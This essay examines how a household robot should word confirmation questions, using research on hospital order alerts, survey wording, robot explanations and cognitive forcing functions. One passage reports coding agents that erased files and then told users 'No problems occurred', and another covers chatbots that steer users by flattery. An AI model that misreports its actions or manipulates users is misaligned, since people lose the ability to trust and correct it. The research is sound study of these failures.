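Answering 20 questions a day at 6.6 seconds each would take a family a little over two minutes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the hazard. If the hob is hot one time in 200 and a melted board takes 30 minutes to scrape off, a person who approves blindly loses an average of 9 seconds per question. Cutting that loss by 40% would save 3.6 seconds, less than the 6.6 seconds it takes to answer. But if the robot has just seen a pan on the ring and the chance that the hob is hot is one in five, the same cut would save 144 seconds per question. These sums assume the hospital's 40% figure would hold in a kitchen, which nobody has tested.

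### The typing or the pause

Unlike a click, re-entry also delays people for several seconds with the patient's name in front of them, and the delay might be what helps. In five New York emergency departments, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues tested a confirmation box that clinicians could not dismiss for 2.5 seconds (*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, 2015). Clinicians did not have to type anything, yet wrong-patient orders immediately fell by 30% and were still 24.8% below the old rate two years later.

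Green and colleagues did not randomise, and emergency departments differ from whole hospitals, so their 30% is not directly comparable with the 16% and 40% from the earlier trial. Still, their result suggests that much of the benefit of re-entry may come from stopping people long enough to look. Clinicians in the Bronx also said they noticed that they had the wrong patient before they had typed anything, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*.

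The pause also takes time. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of Green's results, wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and the extra time was 2.1 minutes per shift. People looked at the box for 4.2 seconds on average. Preventing one error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, or almost 1,300 boxes.

A photograph adds no time to placing an order. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers 2.6 million orders and links a picture of the patient at the top of the record to significantly fewer wrong-patient orders. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that in a children's hospital system, the odds of an order being cancelled and re-placed were 40% lower when the record had a photo. That equals the effect of re-entry, without any typing. Neither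 study assigned photos at random, so patients with photos may have differed in other ways. A robot could easily do the same by showing the board's outline over the ring where it plans to put the board.

All these safeguards deal with slips, such as when the doctor knows which patient needs the drug but has opened the wrong record. The closest match at home is a mix-up about objects, such as the person thinking of the right-hand stove ring while the robot means the left. Naming the ring would expose that mistake, but it wouldn't help someone who has the correct ring in mind and doesn't know it is hot.

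### A question the doctor has to think about

A later hospital project comes closer to a true content question. In *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems*, Lambert (2022) studied a prompt that appeared when a clinician chose a drug and the patient's record listed no condition that would explain it. The prompt asked what the drug was for and offered a list of likely diagnoses. A clinician who had opened the wrong patient's record or picked a drug with a similar name might notice the mistake when none of the diagnoses fitted.

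After two hospital systems introduced the prompt, clinicians more often abandoned an order before signing it and then placed it for another patient. The rate rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders that met the conditions for the prompt. They also more often abandoned an order for one drug and ordered another with a similar name, with the rate rising from 280 to 373 per 100,000. Together, these increases amount to about one extra abandoned order for every 470 prompts. Lambert counts each as an error that the clinician caught.

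That interpretation is reasonable but not certain. If the prompt caught wrong-patient errors before signing, clinicians should have had fewer to cancel afterwards. Lambert had predicted a small fall in these cancellations, but none occurred. A fall would have been hard to detect, because only about one completed order in eight triggered a prompt and clinicians already rarely cancelled orders in this way. Some of the extra abandoned orders could also have been changes of mind unrelated to any error. The study compared periods before and after the change, without a randomised control group, and the pandemic disrupted one of the hospitals in between.

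The answers were fairly good. When clinicians reviewed the charts, 88% of the added diagnoses were accurate in one system and 90% in the other. About one in ten was wrong, even though trained people were answering about their own patients and choosing from a short list. The prompts also required extra clicks for common drugs, which Lambert lists as a nuisance. To limit this, one system turned the prompt off in emergency departments and for repeat prescriptions.

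### Yes-saying in surveys

Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. This tendency, called acquiescence, shows up when the same people agree with both a statement and its opposite. The usual remedy is an item-specific question, which asks about the matter directly and so gives people no statement to agree with. For example, an interviewer asks people how good their health is, with answers from "very bad" to "very good", instead of asking whether they agree that "my health is good".

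In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) tested the two formats in experiments within the European Social Survey, a cross-national survey of attitudes. The item-specific questions generally gave better measurements. "May I put the board on the hob?" resembles an agree/disagree item because the robot proposes something and the person only has to go along with it. The analogy is limited because most survey questions concern opinions, and a thoughtless answer has no consequences for the respondent.

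Acquiescence also affects yes/no questions about facts, so the safer wording makes "yes" the answer that stops the robot. A habitual yes to "Has anyone used the left ring in the last half hour?" keeps the board off the hob, whereas a habitual yes to "Is the left ring cold?" lets the robot put the board there even if the ring is hot enough to melt it. This protection may wear off as people learn that "no" is the quickest way to get the counter cleared.

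### Turning an explanation into a question

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested whether questions from an AI system make people think. They had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social topics were logically sound. Some got no help, some got the AI's explanation of why the reasoning held or failed, and some got the same material as a question, which left them to draw the conclusion. People who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than the other two groups.

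The AI in that experiment was always correct, so people who simply accepted its explanations would have done well. Questions still helped more than explanations, which is good evidence that they prompted some reasoning. But the experiment didn't test whether questions protect people from an AI that is wrong, which is the main concern with a robot. Questions can also mislead. If the robot asks whether anyone has used the left ring when the right one is hot, it draws attention to the wrong ring.

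The task also required only reasoning, and participants could see the whole statement. The person on the sofa can reason well about hot plastic without knowing the state of the ring.

### What people like answering

People prefer questions that take little effort. In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a simulated robot that looks for one particular object, such as a cabinet, in a home with several similar ones. It collects candidates, asks yes/no questions that divide them, such as "Is there a TV on top?", and rules out those that don't fit each answer. Another method asked open questions, such as what colour and material the cabinet was.

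Twenty volunteers in South Korea answered yes/no and open questions on a computer, with a picture of the right object always on the screen. They used buttons for yes, no and unknown, and typed their answers to the open questions. All 20 preferred the yes/no questions overall, and they preferred them in 96 of the 100 paired trials. The median reply took 2.69 seconds with buttons and 9.25 seconds with typing.

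The volunteers rated comfort, and Kwon and colleagues did not report whether one form produced more accurate answers. Each person also answered 27 open questions but only 13 yes/no questions, because the researchers asked as many of each kind as that method had needed. At the median speeds, the open questions would take over four minutes to answer and the yes/no questions about 35 seconds, so it isn't surprising that people preferred the yes/no questions. The preference might have been weaker if both sets had been the same length.

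Open questions did not get thoughtful replies either. Of the typed answers, 89% had three words or fewer, and the median was one word. A robot that asks "What has been cooking this evening?" should probably expect a very short answer, such as "soup". By contrast, the language model that had played the user in earlier tests wrote whole paragraphs about wood grain and varnish.

Judging by effort alone, a yes/no question about a fact may be a sensible compromise for routine use if open questions are tiring and permission requests are too easy. But nobody in this experiment had to catch a dangerous mistake, and a person could press "no" within 2.69 seconds without looking at the hob.

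### Saying exactly what is needed

Vague wording can defeat even a willing person. Tellex and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, worked with a team of robots that assembled small IKEA tables and sometimes got stuck. Their program chose a request by estimating how a listener would understand each possible sentence. It gave a sentence a high score if most of its plausible readings led to the action the robot needed:

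score = plausibility of the readings with the right action ÷ plausibility of all readings

When two white table legs are in view, "Give me the white leg" has two equally plausible readings and scores ½, while "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" scores close to 1. If a hob has four rings, "Is the ring hot?" scores only ¼ by the same measure.

The researchers showed online workers a picture of a scene and a request, and asked them to pick the matching action from five videos. Workers who read only "Help me" chose correctly 21% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. Accuracy was 47% with fixed phrases such as "Please hand me part 2", 64% with the program's specific requests, and 94% with requests that the researchers wrote by hand. Many of the program's failures came from small ambiguities, such as when people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it.

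Tellex and colleagues then had 16 people work on an assembly task of their own while the robots occasionally asked for help. Eight heard "Please help me" and eight heard specific requests. People made no mistakes in 57% of interventions with the generic request and 78% with the specific ones. The robots eventually got the help they needed in 70% of cases with the generic request and 80% with the specific ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People who heard the generic request could try several things within the 60-second limit, so they often succeeded eventually.

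This is one of the few experiments in which people answered real robots while busy with something else, as they would be at home. But all the requests were harmless, so it measured whether people understood the robot, not whether they would have stopped it from doing damage. People still need to understand the robot to stop it, because someone who takes "the left ring" to mean the back left one may look carefully at a cold ring and give a wrong answer about the hot one.

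### Guesses, missing knowledge and hidden consequences

The weak step in the argument for content questions is that a person can still answer them without looking. If the ring is hot one time in five, someone who always guesses "no" is right 80% of the time but misses every hot ring, as would someone who always grants permission. Removing the habitual yes only makes a careless answer less likely to be right.

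The robot can discourage guessing by sometimes asking for a detail it can verify. If its camera shows a blue pan on the left ring, it can ask which pan is there and treat a wrong answer as a sign that the person isn't looking. These questions take more time and may feel like an exam.

Often the person doesn't know the answer. "I don't know" is an odd reply to "May I?", but it is an ordinary and useful answer to a content question. Kwon and colleagues tested this in simulation by corrupting the user's replies. Their robot found the right object in 23.7% of attempts with the original answers. Success fell to 17.1% when each answer had a one-in-five chance of being reversed, but only to 21.2% when the same share became "I don't know". A wrong answer made the robot discard the right object for good, whereas after an "I don't know" it asked about something else, adding about half a question per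 search. A "don't know" button is therefore a low-effort precaution, provided the robot keeps the board off the hob when someone presses it.

Factual questions can also be less clear than they seem. In 35 of the 134 attempts in which Kwon's robot wrongly ruled out its target, two AI models gave different answers to a yes/no question, such as whether a shade of brown counted as light. "Has anyone used the left ring recently?" has the same problem, because people may disagree about what counts as recent. Replacing "recently" with "in the last half hour" is better, though a large cast-iron pan may keep a ring hot for longer.

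The most serious objection to asking about facts is that a person may answer truthfully without realising what the answer authorises. When the robot asks whether anyone has used the left ring, the daughter upstairs says "no" without knowing that the robot is about to put a board there. If she had known, she might have mentioned that her brother spilled oil on the hob, or that the board belongs to a neighbour who wants it back. A permission request names the action, so the person can object for a reason the robot never considered. A fact question covers only the hazard the robot suspects, and if it suspects the wrong one, an accurate answer can lead to an accident.

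The robot can avoid much of this by stating its plan before it asks: "I'm about to put the plastic board on the front left ring. Has anyone used that ring in the last half hour?" The daughter can answer the question or object to the plan. This message takes longer to hear, and she may still stop listening after "I'm about to". But if she answers "yes" or "I don't know", the robot keeps holding the board. How much the robot should also explain its reasons is a separate design choice.

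## Explaining the suspected hazard

A hazard explanation tells people why the robot is asking. Suppose the robot says it plans to put the board on the front left ring and asks whether anyone has used that ring. The daughter upstairs can't tell whether it asks this before every trip to the hob or saw a pan there ten minutes ago. If the robot mentioned the pan, she might remember that her brother had only just taken the soup off the heat.

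### The parts of an explanation

Designers of warning labels usually work with four parts: a signal word such as "Danger" or "Caution", the hazard, the consequence of ignoring it, and an instruction for avoiding it. "Caution: hot surface. Can burn skin. Do not touch until cool" has all four. The writer of that label knew it applied to every hob of that kind, but the robot is only guessing about a particular ring at a particular time, so the person also needs to know what the guess is based on and what the robot can't sense.

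| Part | Poor version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "this item" | The plastic board, going on the front left ring |
| Possible harm | "a thermal risk" | It could melt |
| Evidence | None | A pan stood there ten minutes ago |
| What the robot cannot perceive | None | Whether the glass is still hot |
| Consequence of proceeding | None | Half an hour of scraping |
| Safer alternative | None | The drying rack |

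The poor version, spoken aloud, is "Caution: placing this item may present a thermal risk. Shall I proceed?" It sounds careful, but the listener can't do anything with it except say yes or no. Here is the good one:

"I'm about to put the plastic board on the front left ring, where it could melt. A pan was on that ring ten minutes ago, and I can't see whether the glass is still hot. If it is, scraping the plastic off will take about half an hour. Could you hold a hand above the ring and tell me if it's warm? Otherwise I'll put the board in the drying rack."

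The query has no signal word, because a family that heard "Caution" before every question about dishes would soon stop noticing it. Its last sentence also makes it safe for the family not to answer.

The good version has 72 words and takes 29 seconds to say at an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute, so twenty a day would take almost ten minutes. The robot can show most of it on a screen, or wait until somebody asks. "A pan was on the front left ring ten minutes ago. Is it still hot? This board would melt" takes under eight seconds and keeps the object, the evidence and the harm. Those are probably the parts to keep, because the listener is least likely to supply them herself.

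### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Software agents often ask for approval without stating the consequence of the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 reports of agents misusing files, includes an example from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex then asked to run a dense line of code that tested whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for both words. The user had to decode the line to learn that it would change one word. One possible reply was to approve and never be asked about that editing command again, a permission that covers far more than one word in one file.

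Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises everything in the script, including anything an attacker has hidden there. A robot's question such as "May I put the board on the hob?" is easier to read than code, but it also doesn't show everything the person would be approving.

The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes and shows the user which files they would modify, delete or rename. The user then keeps or discards the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so when a program tries to open a private key, YoloFS blocks it and asks the user about that file by name. Agents that could see the effects of their own commands noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. On 112 routine tasks, they succeeded as often as before and interrupted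 the user less. These results concern the agents' corrections and the number of interruptions, so we still don't know how many more errors a person catches when a prompt shows effects.

A kitchen robot can copy only part of this. It can put a board in the rack and take it out again, but it can't melt a board as a test and then restore it. So it has to predict the effect, and its explanation will be no more accurate than that prediction.

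### What people need to hear before they can help

People usually haven't been watching a robot when it interrupts them. *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) described CoBot, a wheeled robot that led visitors to their meetings and sometimes lost track of its location. It then asked the visitor to click on its position on a map. The five visitors in the trial had never been in the building, but all of them could answer because they could read the label on the nearest door. CoBot's software also treated each click as approximate and spread its new estimate around the point. Four of the five visitors felt that it asked too often, though four said they would use it again.

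Rosenthal and Veloso also worked with Anind Dey on what such questions should contain. They ran two experiments in which a hidden person operated the robot. In one, people built things out of blocks while a toy robot asked them about the blocks' shapes. In the other, a full-sized mobile robot asked people where it was. The researchers varied four kinds of information: the context around the robot, the robot's own prediction, how uncertain it was, and feedback about the sensors behind the prediction. The same combination gave the most accurate answers in both experiments, which is encouraging because the tasks were so different. It also beat the combination that a group of human-robot interaction specialists had expected to do best. A manufacturer should therefore test its wording on ordinary people before trusting its designers' instincts.

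For the hob, the context is the pan and the ring, the prediction is that the ring may be hot, the uncertainty is one chance in five, and the sensor feedback is that the camera can't detect heat. But the experiments asked about blocks and corridors, where wrong answers posed no danger. They measured whether people described the world correctly, which is only part of stopping a bad action.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, came closer to a home. They simulated a robot that carries things such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and stopped it with one of six faults. Seventy people without special knowledge watched it fail, then had to name the cause and choose a remedy. After six failures with no explanation, they saw twelve more. One group still got no explanation, and the other four got different amounts of information:

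| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed action | "Robot could not find the object." |
| Failed action and context | The same, with the reason: the object is hidden from view |
| Failed action and last completed step | The robot has finished scanning from where it stands but hasn't found the object |
| All three | It has finished scanning, and the object is hidden from view |

People who learned the context improved more at naming the cause than people who heard only which action had failed, and more at choosing a remedy than people who got no explanation. Knowing the last completed step also helped people name causes, probably because it let them rule out everything that had already gone right. So a robot that adds "I've checked that the ring is empty" leaves the person fewer possible hazards to consider.

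Some of the faults were visible in the pictures, and others were inside the robot. The full explanation helped people name both kinds of cause, but for choosing a remedy it was reliably better than no explanation only when the cause was invisible. That is promising for a hot ring, which looks like a cold one. However, the groups had only 13 to 15 people each. Every explanation was also true and more or less contained the answer participants had to give, so somebody who believed every word would have scored very well. Das and colleagues showed that people understood the robot, but they did not test whether people would notice when it was wrong, which a family also has to do.

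There is some evidence that an explanation can prompt people to look for themselves. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a field study of an urban robot that displayed its uncertainty about the way ahead on a screen behind a peephole. Passersby stepped in to help 29 times, and in 27 of those cases they had first looked into the peephole and read the message. People commonly examined the obstacle and the path before they replied, and four cleared the way themselves, which is engaged judgment or close to it. But these people had chosen to stop for a novelty, and groups often laughed and called the robot cute. A family whose robot asks many questions a day will be harder to interest.

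### The dispute over AI explanations

Research on AI advice is less encouraging. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's advice even when it is wrong. One plausible reason is that an explanation makes the machine look competent whether or not anyone follows the reasoning. If so, a robot that says "I've considered the heat, and the ring should be fine" would be making a worse query than one that only asks permission.

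Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations can reduce overreliance. In five studies, 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI, and the researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much a right answer paid. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze alone. On a large maze, checking whether a marked route runs into a wall is much quicker than finding a route. If the explanation is a page of directions, it saves no effort, and people go back to accepting the answer.

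The two findings are compatible. An explanation helps people notice the machine's mistakes if they can easily check it, but otherwise gives them a reason to trust the machine. On this account, whether people can check a robot's explanation matters more than whether the robot gives one.

The same point follows from the rule that looking is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose the daughter assumes the ordinary odds of one hot ring in 200, and a melted board would lose her 30 minutes. Going downstairs to test the ring takes 90 seconds and tells her for certain whether it is hot. Studying a long explanation takes 30 seconds and glancing at a good photograph takes five, and either would reveal a hot ring four times in five.

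| What she does | Effort (seconds) | Average loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves without looking | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Goes down and tests the ring | 90 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Studies the long explanation | 30 | 1.8 | 31.8 |
| Glances at the photograph | 5 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Only the glance is better than blind approval. The long explanation contains the same information, but reading it is more than three times as burdensome as saying yes, so she will sensibly ignore it.

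The robot should therefore mention early on something the person can verify at a glance. For example, it could say "There was a pan on that ring ten minutes ago" and show the photograph. "My model estimates an 80% probability that the surface is safe" doesn't meet this standard, because nobody in the house can check an estimate. The numbers in the table are guesses, and checking was easier in the mazes than it would be in a kitchen, because everything people needed was already on the screen, while at home the person may be in the bath and unable to see the hob.

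Timing matters as well. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings about chatbots that manipulate their users, such as by flattering them or pushing a brand. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. Without a warning, people went along with 71.7% of the steered recommendations. When an animated dog on the screen warned them at the moment of steering, they went along with 53.7%. Briefing people about the tricks beforehand made no significant difference. A robot should therefore mention the melting plastic while it is holding the board, since a safety lesson on the day the robot was unpacked is unlikely to be enough.

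More than half of the steered recommendations still succeeded, and 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, so the warnings changed what some people did without making them much better at saying what was wrong. The compliance figures cover only the steered recommendations, so people may have become warier of everything the chatbot suggested. Even a good explanation doesn't help people who ignore it. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, explanations alone were less effective against overreliance than steps that made people think before accepting.

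### A hazard that nobody can see

Residual heat is a hard test for the rule because the ring's dark glass looks the same at 20 degrees as at 150.

Suppose the robot has seen the pan, so the chance that the ring is hot is one in five. It says "The ring may be hot. Could you take a look?" The father looks over, sees no red glow and says it's fine. If one hot ring in ten is still switched on and glowing, the chance that this one is hot, given that it isn't glowing, is

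(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18.

Looking has lowered the risk from 20% to 18%, but he now believes he has checked. That could be worse than not looking, because he would defend his answer if the robot asked again. If he instead holds a hand above the ring, and would notice 19 out of 20 hot rings, the risk falls to about 1%. The earlier assumption that looking reveals the heat four times in five is fair for someone who uses a hand, but much too generous for someone who only glances at the glass.

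The robot therefore has to name a check that works, because "take a look" leaves people to choose one that doesn't. Someone in the kitchen can hold a hand above the glass, which takes longer than a glance. For someone upstairs, the best the robot can do is show its evidence. The daughter can't feel the heat in a photograph, but she can see which pan it was. If it is the soup pot, she knows the ring is hot. If it is the frying pan that has been drying there since lunch, the robot has drawn the wrong conclusion from a true observation, and she can quickly correct it.

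Some hazards have no visible trace and can't be checked quickly. For example, nobody can tell by looking whether a glass dish has a hairline crack that will give way when the robot fills it with boiling water. To explain this hazard honestly, the robot would have to admit that the person can't find out either, and then offer a different dish. Even if the robot explains the danger well, the family's approval gives it no new information about whether the dish is cracked.

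Das and colleagues found that, for hidden causes, the full explanation helped most clearly with choosing a remedy. But hidden causes are also the ones people are least able to verify, so they have to rely on the robot's word and will accept a false explanation as readily as a true one.

### How explanations mislead

A true explanation can still reassure people about things it doesn't cover. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) assume that people treat a robot's questions as signs of what it does and doesn't know. In their example, a robot has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them, so it shows its owner two movements and asks which is better. If one of the movements also fails to stack the dishes, the owner wrongly concludes that the robot is still confused about stacking. If both stack them properly, the owner may infer that the robot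 has mastered that part. In their tests, people learned no more about what the robot knew from questions chosen only to inform the robot than from random questions. A method that also considered what the questions would show people kept them informed, and the robot learned just as quickly.

The same inference could be dangerous at the hob. A robot that asks only about heat gives the impression that it has dealt with everything else, when it may never have considered spilled oil. It can partly guard against this by saying what it can't perceive, as in "I haven't checked for spills". A robot has too many blind spots to list, so it should mention the few that could matter for this action and that the listener might know about.

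A related problem is that once a family has learned that risky proposals come with an explanation, a question without one will seem safe. Suppose the family used to catch half of all unsafe proposals, but now catches 90% of those the robot flags and none of the others. If the robot flags 16 of 20 unsafe proposals, the family catches about 14 instead of 10. If it flags only 10, the family catches nine. On these assumptions, explanations help only if the robot recognises more than 56% of the hazards, and the person installing it in a new kitchen has no easy way of knowing whether it does.

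A robot that includes its guess in a question can also shape the answer. "That ring will have cooled by now, won't it?" invites agreement, and it might even alter what the person thinks they remember. *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* reports an experiment by Cindy Bethel's team at Mississippi State University, in which 100 people watched a slide show of a theft and then answered questions about it. Some questions mentioned objects that were never in the scene. When a human interviewer asked these misleading questions, witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of witnesses who hadn't been misled. The report presents a small humanoid robot, secretly controlled by a human, as a way to avoid this problem.

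That is mildly good news for household robots, but it doesn't settle the matter. A witness has no reason to think that a toy-sized robot knows anything about the theft, whereas a family may well believe that a robot which has been in the kitchen all evening knows whether the hob is hot. It is safer for the robot to give the evidence without a guess: "There was a pan on that ring ten minutes ago. Is it still hot?" If it does guess, it should name the dangerous possibility, because wrongly swaying someone towards "cold" may melt the board, whereas wrongly swaying them towards "hot" only sends the board to the rack unnecessarily. Needless refusals add up too, though, and people will stop listening to a robot that always predicts disaster.

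An explanation that sounds right but is wrong is the worst kind. Das and colleagues also trained a model to write explanations and tested it on an office that was not in its training data. It produced the correct explanation about 82% of the time. Some of its errors named a completely different cause, such as an object being too far away when the actual problem was a fault in the robot's controller. A person trying to help would then move the object closer, and the robot would fail again. The wording would not have warned them, because the false explanation was as fluent as the true one. According to research reviewed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, trust in chatbots often depends more on fluency and apparent authority than on accuracy.

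The file study suggests that a system's own account of events is a poor source for explaining a suspected hazard. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. YoloFS avoids this problem by taking its list of changes from the file system, which records what the agent did regardless of what the agent believes.

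A robot could do something similar by filling in the evidence from its sensor records and using the language model only for the phrasing. It would show the daughter the camera's photograph of the pan, with the time on it and the ring outlined. The robot might still pick the wrong picture or outline the wrong ring, but she can see that mistake. If it only tells her that "the ring was clear all evening", she has nothing to check the sentence against.

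## Cognitive forcing functions: interfaces that require thought before acceptance

A photograph of the pan protects the board only if the daughter looks at it before she answers, and an explanation leaves her free not to look. A cognitive forcing function limits that freedom by adding a step to the decision that interrupts quick acceptance and requires some thought first.

Cognitive forcing functions come from medical diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence that doctors who reach a wrong diagnosis very often know enough to reach the right one, but are misled by a bias or put the evidence together badly. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, call such bias an important source of error that is hard to teach about. Medical schools can warn students about common traps, whereas a forcing function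 acts while the doctor is deciding. It might be a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out", or a rule that she must exclude one other illness before accepting her first diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which such interruptions improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

A cognitive forcing function makes people do something before they can accept a proposal, whereas an explanation gives them facts. An interface can use both. A delay alone doesn't force people to do anything. The box that Green and colleagues kept on hospital screens for 2.5 seconds gave doctors time to notice the wrong patient's name, but they could have looked away instead. A delay works as a forcing function only if people use it to work out their own answer, so they need to see the problem while they wait.

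### Making someone think about the hob

Researchers have tested at least six types, and a robot holding a plastic board could try any of them.

| Type | What the robot does | How someone can get past it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Asks "Where should this board go?" and gives its own plan only after the reply | Names the usual place, then agrees with the robot |
| Reveal on request | Asks the same question and gives its plan only if the person wants to hear it | Asks for the plan at once and accepts it |
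| Enforced wait | Asks the same question, then stays silent for 30 seconds before giving its plan | Thinks about something else |
| Naming an assumption | "I plan to use the left ring. Am I assuming that it's cold, or that the board is dry?" | Picks either |
| What-if question | "What would happen if the left ring were still hot?" | "The board would melt" |
| Partial explanation | "There was a pan on that ring ten minutes ago", with no conclusion | "OK" |

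A person can answer the what-if question correctly and thoughtfully without telling the robot whether to go ahead. For example, "The board would melt" is an equally correct answer when the ring is cold.

Requiring people to type a patient's initials before ordering a drug is another forcing function, though they can confirm that detail without judging the order.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known test of forcing functions with an AI adviser. They recruited 260 online workers in the United States and paid them $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work. They excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had seen only designs that the paper doesn't cover, which left 199.

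Each question showed a photograph of a meal. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour from a second list of about ten. Someone guessing at random would get the first choice right 10% of the time and both right 1% of the time.

The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes. It identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that contained little carbohydrate. It might, for example, miss the rice in a meal and suggest replacing the peppers.

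One group of participants worked without the AI. Two designs showed its advice immediately, with a list of the ingredients it had recognised and an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining three designs were forcing functions that used the same explanation:

- On demand: the advice stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it.
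- Update: participants made both choices alone, then saw the advice and could change their answers.
- Wait: the message "AI is processing the image" stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the advice appeared.

None of these designs asked people to consider why the AI might be wrong, although Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) later said the experiment did. Each participant used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12.

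| | No AI | Explanation only | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong:** found the main carbohydrate source | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **AI wrong:** followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| **AI wrong:** got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **All questions:** found the main carbohydrate source | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **All questions:** got both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

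When the AI was wrong, forcing functions more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient and reduced the share who followed the AI. Both differences were statistically significant. But people with a forcing function still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

The result is weaker for the full decision, which included the replacement. The AI's wrong answer was copied by 26% of people with a forcing function and 30% of those who only got an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Forcing functions did raise the share who got both choices right, from 3% to 9%.

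The 64% is striking because the mistake was easy to spot. The AI's list of recognised ingredients was next to the photograph, and comparing the two would have shown that the rice was missing. So people don't always check an explanation, even when they can do it at a glance. These participants had little reason to check, since only the top performer in each batch earned a bonus, of $3, whereas a family with its own board at stake has more to lose.

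### Better judgement or less attention to the AI

Forcing didn't improve accuracy over all the questions, even though it helped when the AI was wrong. The gain on those questions must have come with a loss on the others. The published averages allow a rough estimate of its size. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so if people with only an explanation found the right ingredient 56% of the time overall and 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, they found it

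(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 72%

of the time when the AI was right. The same calculation gives 67% for people with a forcing function and 40% for people without AI. Forcing therefore cost about five percentage points on the questions where the AI's advice was good.

People using the forcing functions were probably rejecting bad advice more often than good, not just using the AI less. Using it less could also have prevented errors, since someone who never clicked the button in the on-demand design, for instance, couldn't be misled. But if that were the whole explanation, people would have had to ignore the AI about 46% of the time to reach 27% accuracy on the questions it got wrong. Ignoring it that often regardless of its advice would have cut their accuracy on the other questions to about 57%, and they seem to have managed about 67%. The estimate is rough because it combines rounded averages.

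For a family, the equivalent of that five-point loss is refusing a safe proposal. That is a small nuisance if the board goes in the rack, but if only one proposal in 200 were unsafe, the family would refuse more safe proposals than unsafe ones.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. However, only about 44 users tried each design, and each user saw three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It gives a robot designer no good reason to prefer a 30-second wait to asking users for their own answer first.

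### What people thought of being made to think

On a scale of 1 to 5, participants also rated the forcing functions as more complex than the plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64), a statistically significant difference. With forcing functions, they trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but these differences could be due to chance. They found the task about equally difficult with both kinds of help, and preferred both to working alone.

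The paper's summary describes a trade-off in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence is mainly correlational: people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its AI was wrong. But lower trust may be a result of catching the AI's mistakes as well as a cause, because someone who notices that the AI has missed the rice has good reason to trust it less. For a household robot, a small drop in trust after people have caught its mistakes would be a good sign.

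The ratings varied with a personality trait called Need for Cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* summarises evidence from several fields that people high in this trait look for more information and process it more deeply. Buçinca and colleagues measured the trait with four questions and split the participants at the median score.

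| | High scorers, explanation only | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, explanation only | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Got both choices right when the AI was wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
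| Wish to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

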